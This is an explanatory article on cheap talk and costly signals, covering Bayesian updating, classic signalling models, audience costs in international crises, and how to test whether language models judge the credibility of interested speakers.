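# Do language models discount cheap talk and read costly signals correctly?

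## What are cheap talk and costly signals?

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and gives the listener no way to verify it. Examples include a foreign ministry declaring its "unshakeable commitment" to an ally and a car dealer saying that another buyer is coming at four. A costly signal is an act or statement that costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one, which makes it evidence of sincerity. Economists developed much of the theory of both in the 1970s and 1980s, and political scientists use it to work out which threats and promises are credible.

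People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to weigh advice, bargain, and analyse what governments and companies say. Each task requires the model to judge how much to believe someone who may have reasons to mislead it. The theory of cheap talk and costly signals gives a standard for checking that judgment.

The set-up has two parties, a sender and a receiver. The sender has a type, a private fact such as whether a government would really carry out its threat. The sender speaks or acts, and the receiver has to decide what to believe about the type. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) gives the usual order of play. Chance picks the type, with probabilities that both parties know. The sender alone learns the type and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message, revises its earlier belief (the prior) into a new one (the posterior),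 and acts.

### How far should a message move a belief?

Bayes' rule fixes the step from prior to posterior. It is easiest to use in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page in an online guide to mathematics, states it that way:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere sender would send this message, divided by the probability that an insincere one would.

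Suppose a government promises to defend an ally, and experience suggests that 30% of governments in its position mean it. The prior is 0.30, so the odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The government then repeats its promise. Sincere and insincere governments all do this, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior is still 0.30. Next, the government stations its own soldiers on the ally's border. If 90% of sincere governments would do this but only 10% of insincere ones would, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise to about 3.86, which is a probability of 0.79.

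| What the receiver sees | Sincere senders who do this | Insincere senders who do this | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that everyone makes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.30 |
| An act that many bluffers copy | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| An act that few bluffers copy | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.79 |
| A rare act that bluffers almost never copy | 9% | 1% | 9 | 0.79 |
| No act, where 90% and 10% would have acted | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.05 |

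An act's strength as evidence of sincerity depends only on how many times more often sincere governments take it than insincere ones. An act that 9% of sincere governments take is as good evidence as one that 90% take, if insincere governments take each act a ninth as often. Not acting is also evidence. If nearly every sincere government would have sent soldiers, not sending them should lower the belief that a government is sincere from 0.30 to 0.05, so a receiver who only ever revises upwards is making a mistake.

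Arbital also gives the rule in logarithms, where the strength of each new piece of evidence is added to the total. A statement that everyone makes has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A government can therefore repeat such a statement a hundred times, in ever warmer language, without adding any evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* applies the same arithmetic to a medical test. The prior is how common the disease is, and the likelihoods come from the test's error rates. A laboratory can measure those error rates. But a sender has an interest in what the receiver concludes, so the receiver has to work out the two percentages by asking who would gain from sending the message. Game theory helps answer that question.

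### Why free messages sometimes carry information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey for economists outside the specialty, argues that a free message can be useful even though a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. The receiver acts on the message, and the sender is affected by what the receiver does.

Their example is a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, a demanding one that suits an able person or an undemanding one that suits a less able person. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Rayco learns nothing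 from it.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the sender wants the receiver to believe it if, and only if, it is true. Sally's statement passes this test in the first case and fails it in the second. They phrase the receiver's question as "Why would she want me to think that?"

Most real cases lie between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives what is still the standard model of them. In its simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the truth. The sender wants the action to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wanted.

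The receiver cannot just subtract the sender's bias, because the sender would anticipate it. If the receiver took 0.12 off every figure, the sender would add another 0.12, and no precise figure would keep a stable meaning. Vague messages can keep one. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one holds the truth. This theorem is correct, but its original proof contained mistakes, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired.

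*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models in the sender's role, gives the exact numbers for several biases. With a bias of 0.12, the sender can credibly send at most two messages, "low" when the truth is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above. The receiver acts on the middle of each interval, 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high".

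A few cases show why the sender sticks to this. When the truth is 0.20, the sender would like an action of 0.32. "Low" produces 0.13, which is 0.19 too low, and "high" produces 0.63, which is 0.31 too high. So the sender honestly says "low", though it would have preferred to exaggerate slightly. When the truth is 0.30, the sender wants 0.42, and "high" is closer. The cut has to be at 0.26 because the sender then wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two actions, and is indifferent between the messages.

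The intervals are unequal because the sender wants the receiver to choose an action above the truth. If both sides tried to put the cut at 0.5, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a sender with a truth of 0.45 would want 0.57 and say "high". The receiver, expecting this, would infer a lower value from "high", and the cut would move down until it reached 0.26. As in ordinary experience with interested parties, a statement that goes with the sender's bias is less informative than one that goes against it. "High" leaves the receiver with an interval 0.74 wide, and "low" leaves one 0.26 wide.

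The same condition limits the number of messages. At each cut the sender is indifferent between the messages on either side, which makes every interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.12, that difference is 0.48. Two intervals fit, with lengths of 0.26 and 0.74, but three do not, because even if the first had no length, the other two would need 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to more than 1. In general, N messages require N(N − 1) to be less than 1 divided by twice the bias. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages and a bias of 0.04 up to four. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which carries no information because the sender sends it whatever the truth is.

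So free messages gradually become less informative as interests diverge, until they carry no information at all. Comparisons can be an exception, which matters for sellers and politicians. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, describes a seller with two goods who wants a sale and does not care which good sells. "My goods are excellent" is uninformative, but "This one is better than that one" is credible because the seller has no reason to lie about the ranking. In the lecture's example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also makes the buyer better off, a benefit the buyer would miss by dismissing everything the seller says.

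Threats and promises are about what the sender will do later, so Farrell and Rabin add a second test. A message is self-committing if the sender, once believed, has a reason to follow through. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together. "I will work hard on our joint project" fails both when each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does.

In a harder case, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes for rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts rabbits. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a hunter who privately intends to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the message is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his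 argument but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. Specialists can thus disagree about how to read a simple promise even when they know all the payoffs.

### What makes a costly signal work

When talk fails, as it does for the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless, the sender can try to prove the point by doing something costly. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed which kinds of cost can serve as proof. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Applicants can acquire education, which in this deliberately simplified version teaches them nothing useful. A given level of education costs the abler applicants half as much, in money and effort, as it costs the less able ones.

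Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. Any other amount of education earns nothing extra, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly the required level. Applicants who reach it are taken for able workers and earn 1 more. For a less able applicant, the cost of reaching it equals the level itself, so education isn't worthwhile if the level is above 1. An abler applicant's cost is half that, so education is worthwhile if the level is below 2. If the level is between 1 and 2, only the abler applicants get educated, and the employer's beliefs about education turn out to be correct.

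For a costly signal to be credible, its cost must exceed the gain from being believed for the insincere type, but not for the sincere one. An outcome is called separating if different types send different signals, so that receivers can infer the type from the signal, and pooling if all types send the same signal, so that receivers learn nothing about the type from it.

In Spence's job market model, education can be an informative signal only if it costs some types of applicant more than others, however expensive it is. Even if it costs everyone the same, all applicants may still get it. When employers expect a qualification and assume the worst of anyone without it, each applicant finds it worth meeting the requirement at a modest cost, and employers learn nothing because everyone has done so. Raising the cost of a signal that already separates the types doesn't improve it. An education requirement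 of 1.1 sorts the applicants perfectly, and a requirement of 1.9 sorts them equally well but wastes more of their effort.

In politics, a lavish state visit may cost a fortune, but if it costs a bluffing government as much as a sincere one, and both can afford it, the likelihood ratio is 1. Conversely, a signal can be informative yet cost a sincere sender almost nothing, if the sender is penalized only for breaking its word. An example is the penalty that leaders may face for backing down, which political scientists call an audience cost.

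The size of the gain also matters. A bar of 1.5 separates the two groups when being taken for able is worth 1. If that gain rises to 2, the less able applicants will meet the bar too, since it costs them only 1.5. Meeting the bar then no longer distinguishes the groups, even though the act and its cost are unchanged. To read a signal properly, a receiver therefore needs an idea of what it costs a sincere sender, what it costs an insincere one, and how much the insincere one gains by being believed. Even when costs differ, signalling may fail if the available signals come in the wrong sizes. In an example from Spence, education is available only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit is not enough to deter the less able, and three cost the able more than they would gain, so no signalling takes place.

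The same situation can often support either a separating outcome or a pooling one. Zeng goes through a two-type version of Spence's market. Suppose only one worker in a hundred is of the less able type. If nobody gets educated, the employer pays everyone 1.99. The cheapest education that separates the types would leave an able worker with 1.5 after costs, so both types are better off without it. An applicant with no education is then 99% likely to be able, whereas in the separating outcome the lack of education proves that the applicant is less able. The meaning of a missing costly signal therefore depends on what sincere senders in that setting normally do.

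### Two ways to get it wrong

A receiver is credulous if it moves its belief towards a claim by more than the evidence warrants, and over-sceptical if it moves its belief by less, including when the claim is true or the signal is costly. In the example of the ally, a receiver that goes from 0.30 to 0.60 on hearing the government's declaration is credulous. One that goes only to 0.40 on seeing the soldiers is over-sceptical, since the correct posterior was 0.79. A receiver that goes to 0.50 both times makes both errors, though its average belief might look sensible.

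Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They attribute this to people having only an imprecise sense of how informative a signal is. People would have seemed gullible in a test that used only weak signals and stubborn in one that used only strong signals.

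Disbelieving every message can be rational. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them mean anything. Neither side can gain by departing from it alone. Wolitzky treats it as the counterpart of pooling. Farrell and Rabin reply that people who share a language do not behave this way when they have no motive to deceive each other. Instead, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

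A receiver who disbelieves every message also does worse wherever messages carry information. In the game with a bias of 0.12, the average squared error is 0.083 for a receiver who ignores every message and 0.035 for one who listens to the two messages that remain informative. If Rayco ignores Sally when she has no reason to lie, it always gives her the undemanding job and gets 1.5 on average, instead of the 2 it would get by listening. Ignoring costly signals harms the sender too, since a sincere sender has no reason to provide costly proof that the receiver will disregard.

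However, a good score in a game is weak evidence that the player read the messages correctly. Suppose the receiver in that same game takes every figure literally. The sender will add only 0.12 to the truth, because it does not want a bigger exaggeration, and the receiver's average squared error will be about 0.013. This gullible receiver does better than the sophisticated one does in equilibrium, even though it is wrong about the truth nearly every time. Its errors would be much larger if the sender had a larger bias.

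The equilibrium benchmark assumes a sender who lies whenever lying is advantageous, but Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than that, and to question each other less too. Under Bayes' rule, a receiver should judge a message by how the senders it faces actually behave. If they are unusually honest, it should believe more than the equilibrium allows, and it would not be credulous for doing so. The rule also applies to claims that a receiver can check. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that in models of verifiable disclosure, senders can withhold information but cannot lie.

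## When should a political threat or promise be believed?

A state that receives a threat of war cannot check at the time whether the threat is sincere. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that a state that would back down has as much incentive to say it will fight as a state that means it. The receiver therefore has to work out how much making the threat would hurt a government that was bluffing.

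The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about this problem in the 1960s, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window makes his threat credible without proving anything about his courage, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve.

Governments can rarely make it impossible for themselves to back down from a threat. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that democratic leaders can come close by making threats in public, because voters will punish a leader who threatens and then backs down. This penalty is called an audience cost. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes two effects that Fearon expected it to have. A leader who risks the penalty shows resolve, and a leader who did not intend to fight may now prefer fighting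 to being punished. Fearon concluded that democracies should tend to get their way in crises. He also warned that if both sides commit themselves before either learns how resolved the other is, they can end up at war.

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two ways a state can signal. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it sets up a penalty that it will suffer only if it later backs down. Tying hands looks better for the state, since it never suffers the penalty if its threat works.

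Real signals usually mix the two. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its command in the east of the alliance, and its secretary general called this a very clear message to Moscow. The deployment cost money, put NATO's reputation at stake, and made its forces readier to fight.

### A worked example

A simplified version of Sawada and colleagues' model shows how differently the two kinds of signal should change a belief. A defender holds territory that a challenger wants. It is worth 20 to a resolved defender and 10 to an unresolved one, and only the defender knows which type it is. Each side wins a war half the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 7, whether it wins or loses. A resolved defender expects 10 − 7 = 3 from fighting, and an unresolved one expects 5 − 7 = −2. Giving up the territory yields 0, so if the challenger attacks, a resolved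 defender fights and an unresolved one gives way.

If a challenger values the territory at 10, would get it without a fight if the defender gave way, and expects −2 from a war, it should attack unless it is at least 83% sure that the defender will fight. A signal that raises its estimate of that chance from 30% to 79% will therefore not deter it. A challenger that values the territory at only 2 stays away even when its estimate is 30%.

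Suppose the defender can first spend money on something of no military use, and that any challenger who is certain of a fight stays away. Convincing the challenger that the defender will fight is worth 10 to an unresolved defender, which would otherwise lose the territory, and 17 to a resolved one, which would otherwise fight for an expected payoff of 3. Spending between 10 and 17 therefore separates the two types, because only a resolved defender gains from it. Spending 9 does not, because an unresolved defender would spend that much too. The spending costs both types the same, unlike education in Spence's job market, and the signal works because the resolved defender has more to gain.

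Now suppose the defender makes a public threat instead, and its leader would suffer an audience cost of 3 for backing down. An unresolved defender would lose only 2 by fighting, so it too will fight, as it would with any audience cost above 2. It will make this threat willingly as long as the chance of an attack is below 5/6. Both types then threaten, so the challenger learns nothing about how much the defender values the territory, but it should be certain that the defender will fight. A receiver who considers only whether the government cares about the territory will misread this threat.

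At an audience cost of 1, the unresolved defender would rather back down than fight. Bluffing gains it 10 if the challenger stays away and loses it 1 if the challenger attacks, so bluffing is worthwhile while the chance of an attack is below 10/11. Every unresolved defender then makes the threat, so the threat carries no information. If the chance of an attack is above 10/11, no unresolved defender makes the threat, so anyone who does must be resolved. A receiver therefore needs to know how often challengers attack despite such threats.

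| What the defender does | Who does it | Belief that it is resolved | Belief that it will fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a free threat | Both types | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spends 12 in advance | Resolved only | 1 | 1 |
| Spends nothing, where resolved defenders spend 12 | Unresolved only | 0 | 0 |
| Threatens, with an audience cost of 3 | Both types | 0.30 | 1 |
| Threatens, with an audience cost of 1 and few attacks | Both types | 0.30 | 0.30 |

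The signals also differ in how often they lead to war. Suppose one challenger in ten wants the territory so badly that it attacks whatever it believes about the defender. If 30% of defenders are resolved and prove it by spending 12, war breaks out in 3% of cases, because unresolved defenders give way. If an audience cost of 3 makes every defender fight, war breaks out in 10%. Sawada and colleagues show that small audience costs also cause extra wars, because challengers attack to test threats they suspect are bluffs, and some of the defenders they attack are resolved and fight.

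### Four ways to pay for a signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's list is incomplete. A sender can incur a cost now or later, and the amount may or may not depend on whether it carries out its threat. Fearon named two of the four resulting combinations. Quek adds installment costs, which the sender incurs in future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base in an ally's territory. He also adds reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can offset later by carrying out the threat. Packing a bag during a quarrel is a reducible cost, because the packing is useful only if the person leaves.

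Reducible costs may explain why some gestures that cost little still persuade. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did little to help the United States win a war, but it made a war less costly to fight. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this report was among the key intelligence the Soviet leader Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement. A receiver judging such an act has to consider both what it cost and what the sender could do with it afterwards.

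Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that country X had threatened war unless country Z left a disputed territory. Each scenario used only one mechanism and gave the threat's cost as 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

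| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, for good | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A threat that cost 10 was more credible than a free one under three mechanisms. Under installment costs, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. A cost of 2 increased credibility only when it was reducible. For sunk costs, this pattern fits the worked example, in which spending less than 10 has the same effect as spending nothing. Fearon had also suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender lacks the resolve to send a larger one. Quek's respondents knew the scale went up to 10, so they could see that a sender who paid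 2 had held back.

A cost of 0 is the same under every mechanism, yet the average rating of threats with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how the sentence described the zero. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of the highest cost under every mechanism except reducible costs, so the wording evidently influenced people a good deal. The ratings also can't show who read the threats correctly, because nobody knew what the territory was worth to X, and Bayes' rule needs that value to give an answer to compare them with.

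### How large are audience costs?

A public threat commits a leader to act only if the public will punish a retreat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that it will. He surveyed people about hypothetical crises and compared their ratings of a president who threatened force and then backed down with their ratings of one who stayed out from the start. The president who backed down received less support across a wide range of conditions, and the gap grew with the level of escalation.

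In terms of the worked example, Tomz showed that the audience cost is above 0. But the receiver of a threat wants to know whether it is above 2, the point at which backing down hurts the leader more than war does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the cost of going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

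Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make threats that bind them, because they want to keep their options open. The public cares more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether leaders' actions match their words, and it may resent a national humiliation whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive threats do not seem to understand audience costs in the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed war punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In 2012, after studying a dozen great-power crises, the historian Marc Trachtenberg could hardly identify one in which audience costs had mattered much.

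The usual reply is that the historical record is poor evidence about audience costs. If leaders fear the penalty for backing down, they will avoid bluffs that might incur it, and the record will contain few punishments however severe the penalty is. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, tried to solve this problem with a statistical model of crisis bargaining that estimates the audience costs leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They found that audience costs exist under various kinds of regime, are larger for democratic leaders and can be very large. Their method accounts for the missing cases, but the estimates depend on the bargaining model being right. It also doesn't answer Snyder and Borghard's point that vague threats leave the public nothing definite to punish.

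Leaders can keep a threat vague in many ways, such as warning of "grave consequences" without naming any, or promising to respond at a time and place of their choosing. If they have to retreat, they can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned against, or that a boycott or a bigger defence budget was the response they had threatened. Snyder and Borghard report that leaders who did issue unambiguous ultimatums were almost always resolved to fight, and that some wanted an excuse to attack. If bluffers avoid precise ultimatums for any reason, a precise ultimatum is good evidence of resolve, even for a receiver who doubts that audience costs matter.

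Researchers also disagree about why people punish a leader who backs down. One explanation is that people worry about their country's reputation. That would not explain why Americans also mind when a foreign leader backs down, as they did in an experiment reported in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019). Another explanation is that people dislike leaders who say one thing and do another. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, reasoned that the public should then also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and goes in anyway. They tested both kinds of inconsistency in a survey experiment. If people punish inconsistency itself, a receiver has reason to believe a promise of peace as well as a threat, because a leader would be punished for breaking either.

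The penalty also varies from country to country. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) found that it depends on a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries between states. *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* (Baum and Potter, 2013) argues that citizens can punish only the failures they hear about, and that the number of major parties affects whether they hear. Knowing that a country is a democracy is therefore not enough to judge whether its public threats are credible.

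Sawada and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with audience costs, but call the evidence that these costs are typically large enough to commit a leader "thinner". The correct reading of a threat depends on how large the costs are. Sawada and colleagues refer readers to two works from 2026, Hiroyuki Hoshiro's review of thirty years of the theory and Shiping Tang's meta-analysis of case studies.

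### When doing nothing shows resolve

If audience costs are usually small, states need another way to be believed. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state change what its costly acts mean by publicly adopting a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule fixes which costly act, if any, the state will take at each level of resolve. Once the state learns its resolve, it follows the rule but remains free to fight or back down. A law or an automated system could hold it to the rule. DEFCON, the American system of alert levels, is a partial precedent because it ties levels of threat to military preparations fixed in advance.

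An ordinary costly signal has to cost enough to deter bluffers from copying it. A binding rule prevents copying, so the act only has to be visible, and the state can choose the least costly one available. It can also lower its average cost by assigning the act to whichever type, resolved or unresolved, is less likely to occur. Suppose the act costs 0.1 and the state has an 80% chance of turning out resolved. The average cost is 0.08 if the rule makes resolved states act, but only 0.02 if it makes unresolved states act. The state therefore chooses the second rule, and its adversary should take inaction as a sign of resolve and the costly act as a sign of weakness. In the model, this reversal occurs once the chance of high resolve passes one half.

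The result is theoretical, and Sawada and colleagues offer building blocks for such a rule rather than a historical case of the reversal. It also depends heavily on the rule being binding, because an unresolved state that could quietly skip the act would do so to look strong. Still, a receiver who treats every costly signal as proof of resolve will get some cases backwards. In the same model, when every unresolved state is bluffing anyway, a larger audience cost conveys no more information and only increases the bluffers' losses when someone attacks, so a state can be worse off for being able to stake more on its word.

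### Why free threats sometimes work

Experiments suggest that cheap-talk threats deter people more often than theory predicts. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had students play a game in which a defender faced eight potential entrants one after another. Each entrant decided whether to challenge, and the defender decided whether to fight. Entrants knew that one defender in three was strong, meaning it preferred fighting to giving way, and they saw how the defender had treated earlier challengers. After five rounds, defenders could send each entrant a message saying whether they would fight. Only that entrant saw the message, so a broken threat could not damage the defender's reputation. Since all defenders wanted to keep entrants out, in theory the messages should have had no effect.

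When there were no messages, 83% of first entrants challenged the defender, compared with 38% after a threat. Among second entrants facing a defender nobody had yet challenged, the share was 100% without messages and 52% after a threat. The threat's deterrent effect disappeared as entrants saw more of what the defender did, and late in the game a threat made them slightly more likely to challenge.

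These entrants were probably less gullible than they look. In equilibrium, even weak defenders fight early challengers to appear strong to later ones, so the first entrant should stay out with or without a message. By that standard, entering was a mistake, and the threats made that mistake less common. Defenders were also 16% more likely on average to fight in the first period when they could send threats, so entrants who took the threats seriously were responding to a real change in behaviour. Even defenders who had already backed down once fought 17% of the time when they could send messages, compared with less than 3% when they could not. Their threats reduced entry only slightly, from 95% to 85%. Practice may also explain some of the overall drop in entry, since everyone played the version without messages first.

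Tingley and Walter suggest that some players do not fully understand the game, and that an entrant can infer from a threat that this defender does. They also consider that some people dislike lying or like to do what they said they would. Whatever the reason, a stranger's cheap-talk threat deserved some weight in this experiment, and entrants rightly gave it less as better evidence arrived. The players were undergraduates, and experienced diplomats may behave differently, though Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill too.

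People can also fail to respond to a costly signal. Quek describes his 2016 games, in which senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but receivers gave way just as often without it. In the same games, a free threat deterred 51% of online recipients and 56% of those in a laboratory at MIT. Human behaviour is therefore a doubtful standard for reading signals correctly, even where it is a good guide to what people will do.

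### Promises of restraint

A government that wants to reassure a rival has to convince it that no attack is coming. Buying weapons, which helps make a threat credible, undermines that reassurance. The government has to do something that a hostile one would be unwilling to do, such as passing up an easy gain or cutting its offensive forces. But this also exposes a peaceful government to attack. Some scholars, known as offensive realists, argue that governments can almost never reassure each other, because any gesture safe enough for a peaceful state to make is also easy enough for a hostile one to fake.

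The political scientist Andrew Kydd replied with a model in which two states deal with each other twice, first over something small and then over something important. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each player was either benign or hostile and chose in each round whether to cooperate. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 for exploiting a partner who cooperated. A hostile player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for exploiting the partner. Both types earned $0.33 if neither player cooperated, and nothing if they cooperated and their partner did not. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.

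Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign. A hostile player who fakes cooperation in the first round gives up a third of a dollar times that factor. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of exploiting a trusting partner for an extra 67 cents in the second round, an average gain of about 22 cents. Faking therefore stops being profitable once the factor exceeds two thirds. A benign player loses only a third as much on average by cooperating first and has the same 22 cents to gain from finding a benign partner, so it is willing to cooperate until the factor reaches 2. When the factor is between two thirds and 2, a cooperative first move should prove that a player is benign. Kydd concludes more generally that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other.

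The experiment supported the theory's mechanism more than its optimistic predictions. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and players took cooperation as stronger evidence of a benign partner when it was riskier. But when the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60% to 80% of benign pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round at the intermediate stakes, where the theory predicted the best results. Some of this doubt was warranted, since a few hostile players cooperated at first. The rest looks like excessive scepticism, which cost both players money.

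Promises about the distant future are harder still to make credible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They go through Quek's four mechanisms and find two recurring difficulties. First, a cost that looks large today may be trivial beside what a country could gain once it has overwhelming power. Second, the standard models assume that a country's type stays fixed, but it may change because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Audience costs help little, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefits. However, the United States may not need to be fully convincing. A rival that is unsure whether such power is possible may need only a little reassurance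 to decide against a preventive war. The signal has to move the receiver's belief past the point at which the receiver would act differently, as with the challenger who needed to be 83% sure of a fight.

### What this means for testing a model

Suppose two language models read the same public threat from an elected leader. Both start with a 0.30 probability that the leader means it, and one moves to 0.44 while the other moves to 0.79. Either can be correct, depending on how many bluffing leaders would make the same threat. Someone persuaded by Snyder and Borghard could defend 0.44, and someone persuaded by Kurizaki and Whang could defend 0.79. Because that dispute is unsettled, a tester who marks either answer wrong is taking a side in it.

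The dispute disappears if the scenario states the value of the territory, the losses from a war, what the leader would lose by backing down and how likely an attack is. If the audience cost is 3, a model that expects the unresolved defender to give way is clearly wrong. For a real government's threat, it is fairer to ask for a range of beliefs, or to check whether the model's belief moves in the right direction when one relevant fact changes.

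## Do models discount speakers who gain from being believed?

A test with a definite right answer can use a simpler situation than an international crisis, such as a friend recommending a credit card. The tester can state exactly how much the friend earns if the listener follows the recommendation. How much the listener should believe the friend then depends on that amount and on how much the friend cares about the listener.

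Psychologists call a listener vigilant if they adjust their trust to a speaker's knowledge, intentions and incentives. A vigilant listener accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are vigilant about motives. They used a guessing game, a set of recommendations with declared payments, and 300 real YouTube advertisements.

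### How a rational listener reads a recommendation

Their standard of correctness comes from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. It starts with the speaker, who cares partly about what the listener gains and partly about what the speaker gains. A number called benevolence, between 0 and 1, sets the balance:

joint reward = benevolence × listener's reward + (1 − benevolence) × speaker's reward

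The speaker imagines a naive listener who believes whatever they are told, and tends to choose the message that would lead that listener to the action with the highest joint reward. The speaker picks the worse message less often as the gap between the two rewards grows. The vigilant listener knows how the speaker chooses, and uses Bayes' rule to compare how likely this speaker was to recommend the card if it is good and if it is bad.

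As a simplified example, suppose a new credit card is equally likely to be better or worse than the listener's current one. A better card is worth 1 to the listener, a worse card 0, and the current card 0.5. A naive listener always follows the speaker's advice.

A friend with a benevolence of 0.8 who earns no commission gets a joint reward of 0.8 for recommending the card if it is better, and 0.4 for advising against it. If the card is worse, the rewards are 0 and 0.4. In the model, the odds of choosing one message over the other are e^(10 × the difference in reward), where 10 is the constant Oktar and colleagues used in their simulations. The friend's odds of recommending the card are therefore about 55 to 1 if it is better and 1 to 55 if it is worse. A recommendation should raise the listener's belief that the card is better from 0.50 to 0.98.

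Now suppose a stranger has a benevolence of 0.2 and a commission worth 1. Recommending the card is worth 1.0 to the stranger if the card is better and 0.8 if it is worse, while advising against it is worth 0.1 in both cases. The stranger recommends the card more than 99.9% of the time either way, so the listener learns almost nothing and should stay at 0.50.

| Speaker | Commission | Recommends a better card | Recommends a worse card | Belief, from 0.50 |
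|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | None | 98% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Friend | Large | 99.8% | 12% | 0.89 |
| Stranger | None | 73% | 27% | 0.73 |
| Stranger | Large | 99.99% | 99.91% | 0.50 |

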